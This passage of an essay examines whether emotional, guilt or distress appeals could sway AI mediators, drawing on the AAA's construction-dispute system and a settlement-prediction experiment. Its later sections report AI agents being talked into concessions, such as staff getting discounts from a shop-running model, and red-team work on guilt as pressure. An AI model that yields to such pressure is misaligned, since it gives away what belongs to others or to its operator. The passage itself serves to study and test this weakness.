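A typical documents-only construction case leaves little room for emotional, moral or vulnerability appeals. Two businesses disagree about an unpaid invoice, and the contract, photographs and payment records answer most of the questions. An owner might have panic attacks, but the party to the dispute is the company. The AAA chose construction partly because it had many past cases with standardised documents, and it trained the system on its own awards. As with models trained on judges' opinions, this training may have taught the system to leave sympathy out of the reasons it gives.

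The AAA answered "Not yet" when asked whether the service suited complex or subjective cases. Without live witnesses, nobody has to judge who sounds truthful in person. But the intake forms include questions about homeowners, so some parties may be individuals arguing about their own homes.

A claimant pays $2,500 to file, more than the tenant's whole deposit, so small disputes in which one person is desperate for a few hundred pounds will rarely reach the service. In those disputes, an individual often faces a wealthier company or landlord and may have no lawyer to remove the pleading from her statement.

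Consumer disputes also leave room for discretion. Suppose a customer misses the deadline for returning a faulty heater by two days because her father has died. The shop may owe her nothing under its returns policy but still choose to refund her, and a mediator could suggest that without ignoring any rule. It would be harder to tell whether the mediator was making a sensible request for goodwill or rewarding her for mentioning a bereavement. Tenancy disputes, with their inventories, probably leave somewhat less room for discretion.

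Family disputes probably leave the most room for emotional appeals. Two parents who disagree about where a child spends Christmas can't settle it by checking an invoice, and the dispute is partly about their feelings. A father's loneliness may be a fair reason to give him Christmas Eve, but exaggerating it to get the whole holiday would be exploitative.

Results from construction therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about these other disputes. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects its tool to reach consumer and employment cases eventually. Even if the tool passes its tests on building contracts, it will need new tests on claims in which one side describes losing a job or a home.

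### Matching past settlements

In an undated post on the Kluwer Mediation Blog, a practitioner describes giving a language model the papers from twelve anonymised disputes. The practitioner prompted it to summarise each dispute, list the likely results at trial, estimate the probability of each, calculate an expected value and then suggest a settlement figure. After the practitioner had worked carefully on the prompts, every figure was within 10% of what the parties had agreed.

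That is impressive, but twelve disputes is a small sample, and the result may overstate the model's performance if the practitioner refined the prompts on the same cases. It also wouldn't reveal whether an appeal had shifted a proposal by the amount considered here, since a mediator that proposed £360 instead of £400 would be exactly 10% off.

### Agents that gave way to pressure

Outside formal disputes, people have talked AI agents into concessions. In Anthropic's Project Vend, staff persuaded a model running a small shop to give them discounts. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 report by a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), describes guilt as a form of pressure on agents. Both examples make it more plausible that social pressure can change what an agent does, not only how it writes.

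The shop differed from a mediation because no opposing party could object when a customer asked for a discount, and the shop itself bore the loss. The model could also grant the discount alone, whereas an AI mediator needs the landlord's agreement.

An appeal to guilt differs from the tenant's plea because it targets something the mediator has done. A tenant might write, "Your last message made my panic attacks worse, and you owe me for that." If the message really was careless, the mediator should apologise and write more gently, but it shouldn't compensate her with the landlord's money. A mediator trained to make amends might confuse apologising with compensating, so testers should test appeals to guilt separately from appeals to distress.

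### Why the public record is nearly silent

No known public record shows a disputant getting better terms from an AI mediator by making an appeal. This is only weak evidence that appeals fail, because neither party can see what would have happened without one. For example, a tenant may believe she got a better settlement because she mentioned her panic attacks, when the landlord agreed to it because he wanted to finish before the weekend.

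If stories of success did appear, they would be a poor guide to how often appeals work. Suppose 2,000 people try an appeal and it works for 100. If 20% of those who succeed post about it, but only 1% of the others do, readers will see 20 successes and 19 failures. An appeal that works 5% of the time would seem to work about half the time. Reports about AI agents have a similar problem, because an agent that gives away a shop's stock makes a better story than one that refuses.

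Most other evidence from practice is confidential. Mediation is private so that people can speak freely, and the AAA commits in its rules to keeping everything about an arbitration and its award confidential. A platform's operator is therefore in the best position to study how these appeals affect outcomes. With the parties' permission, it could rerun finished disputes with calm versions of the distressed messages and compare the results.
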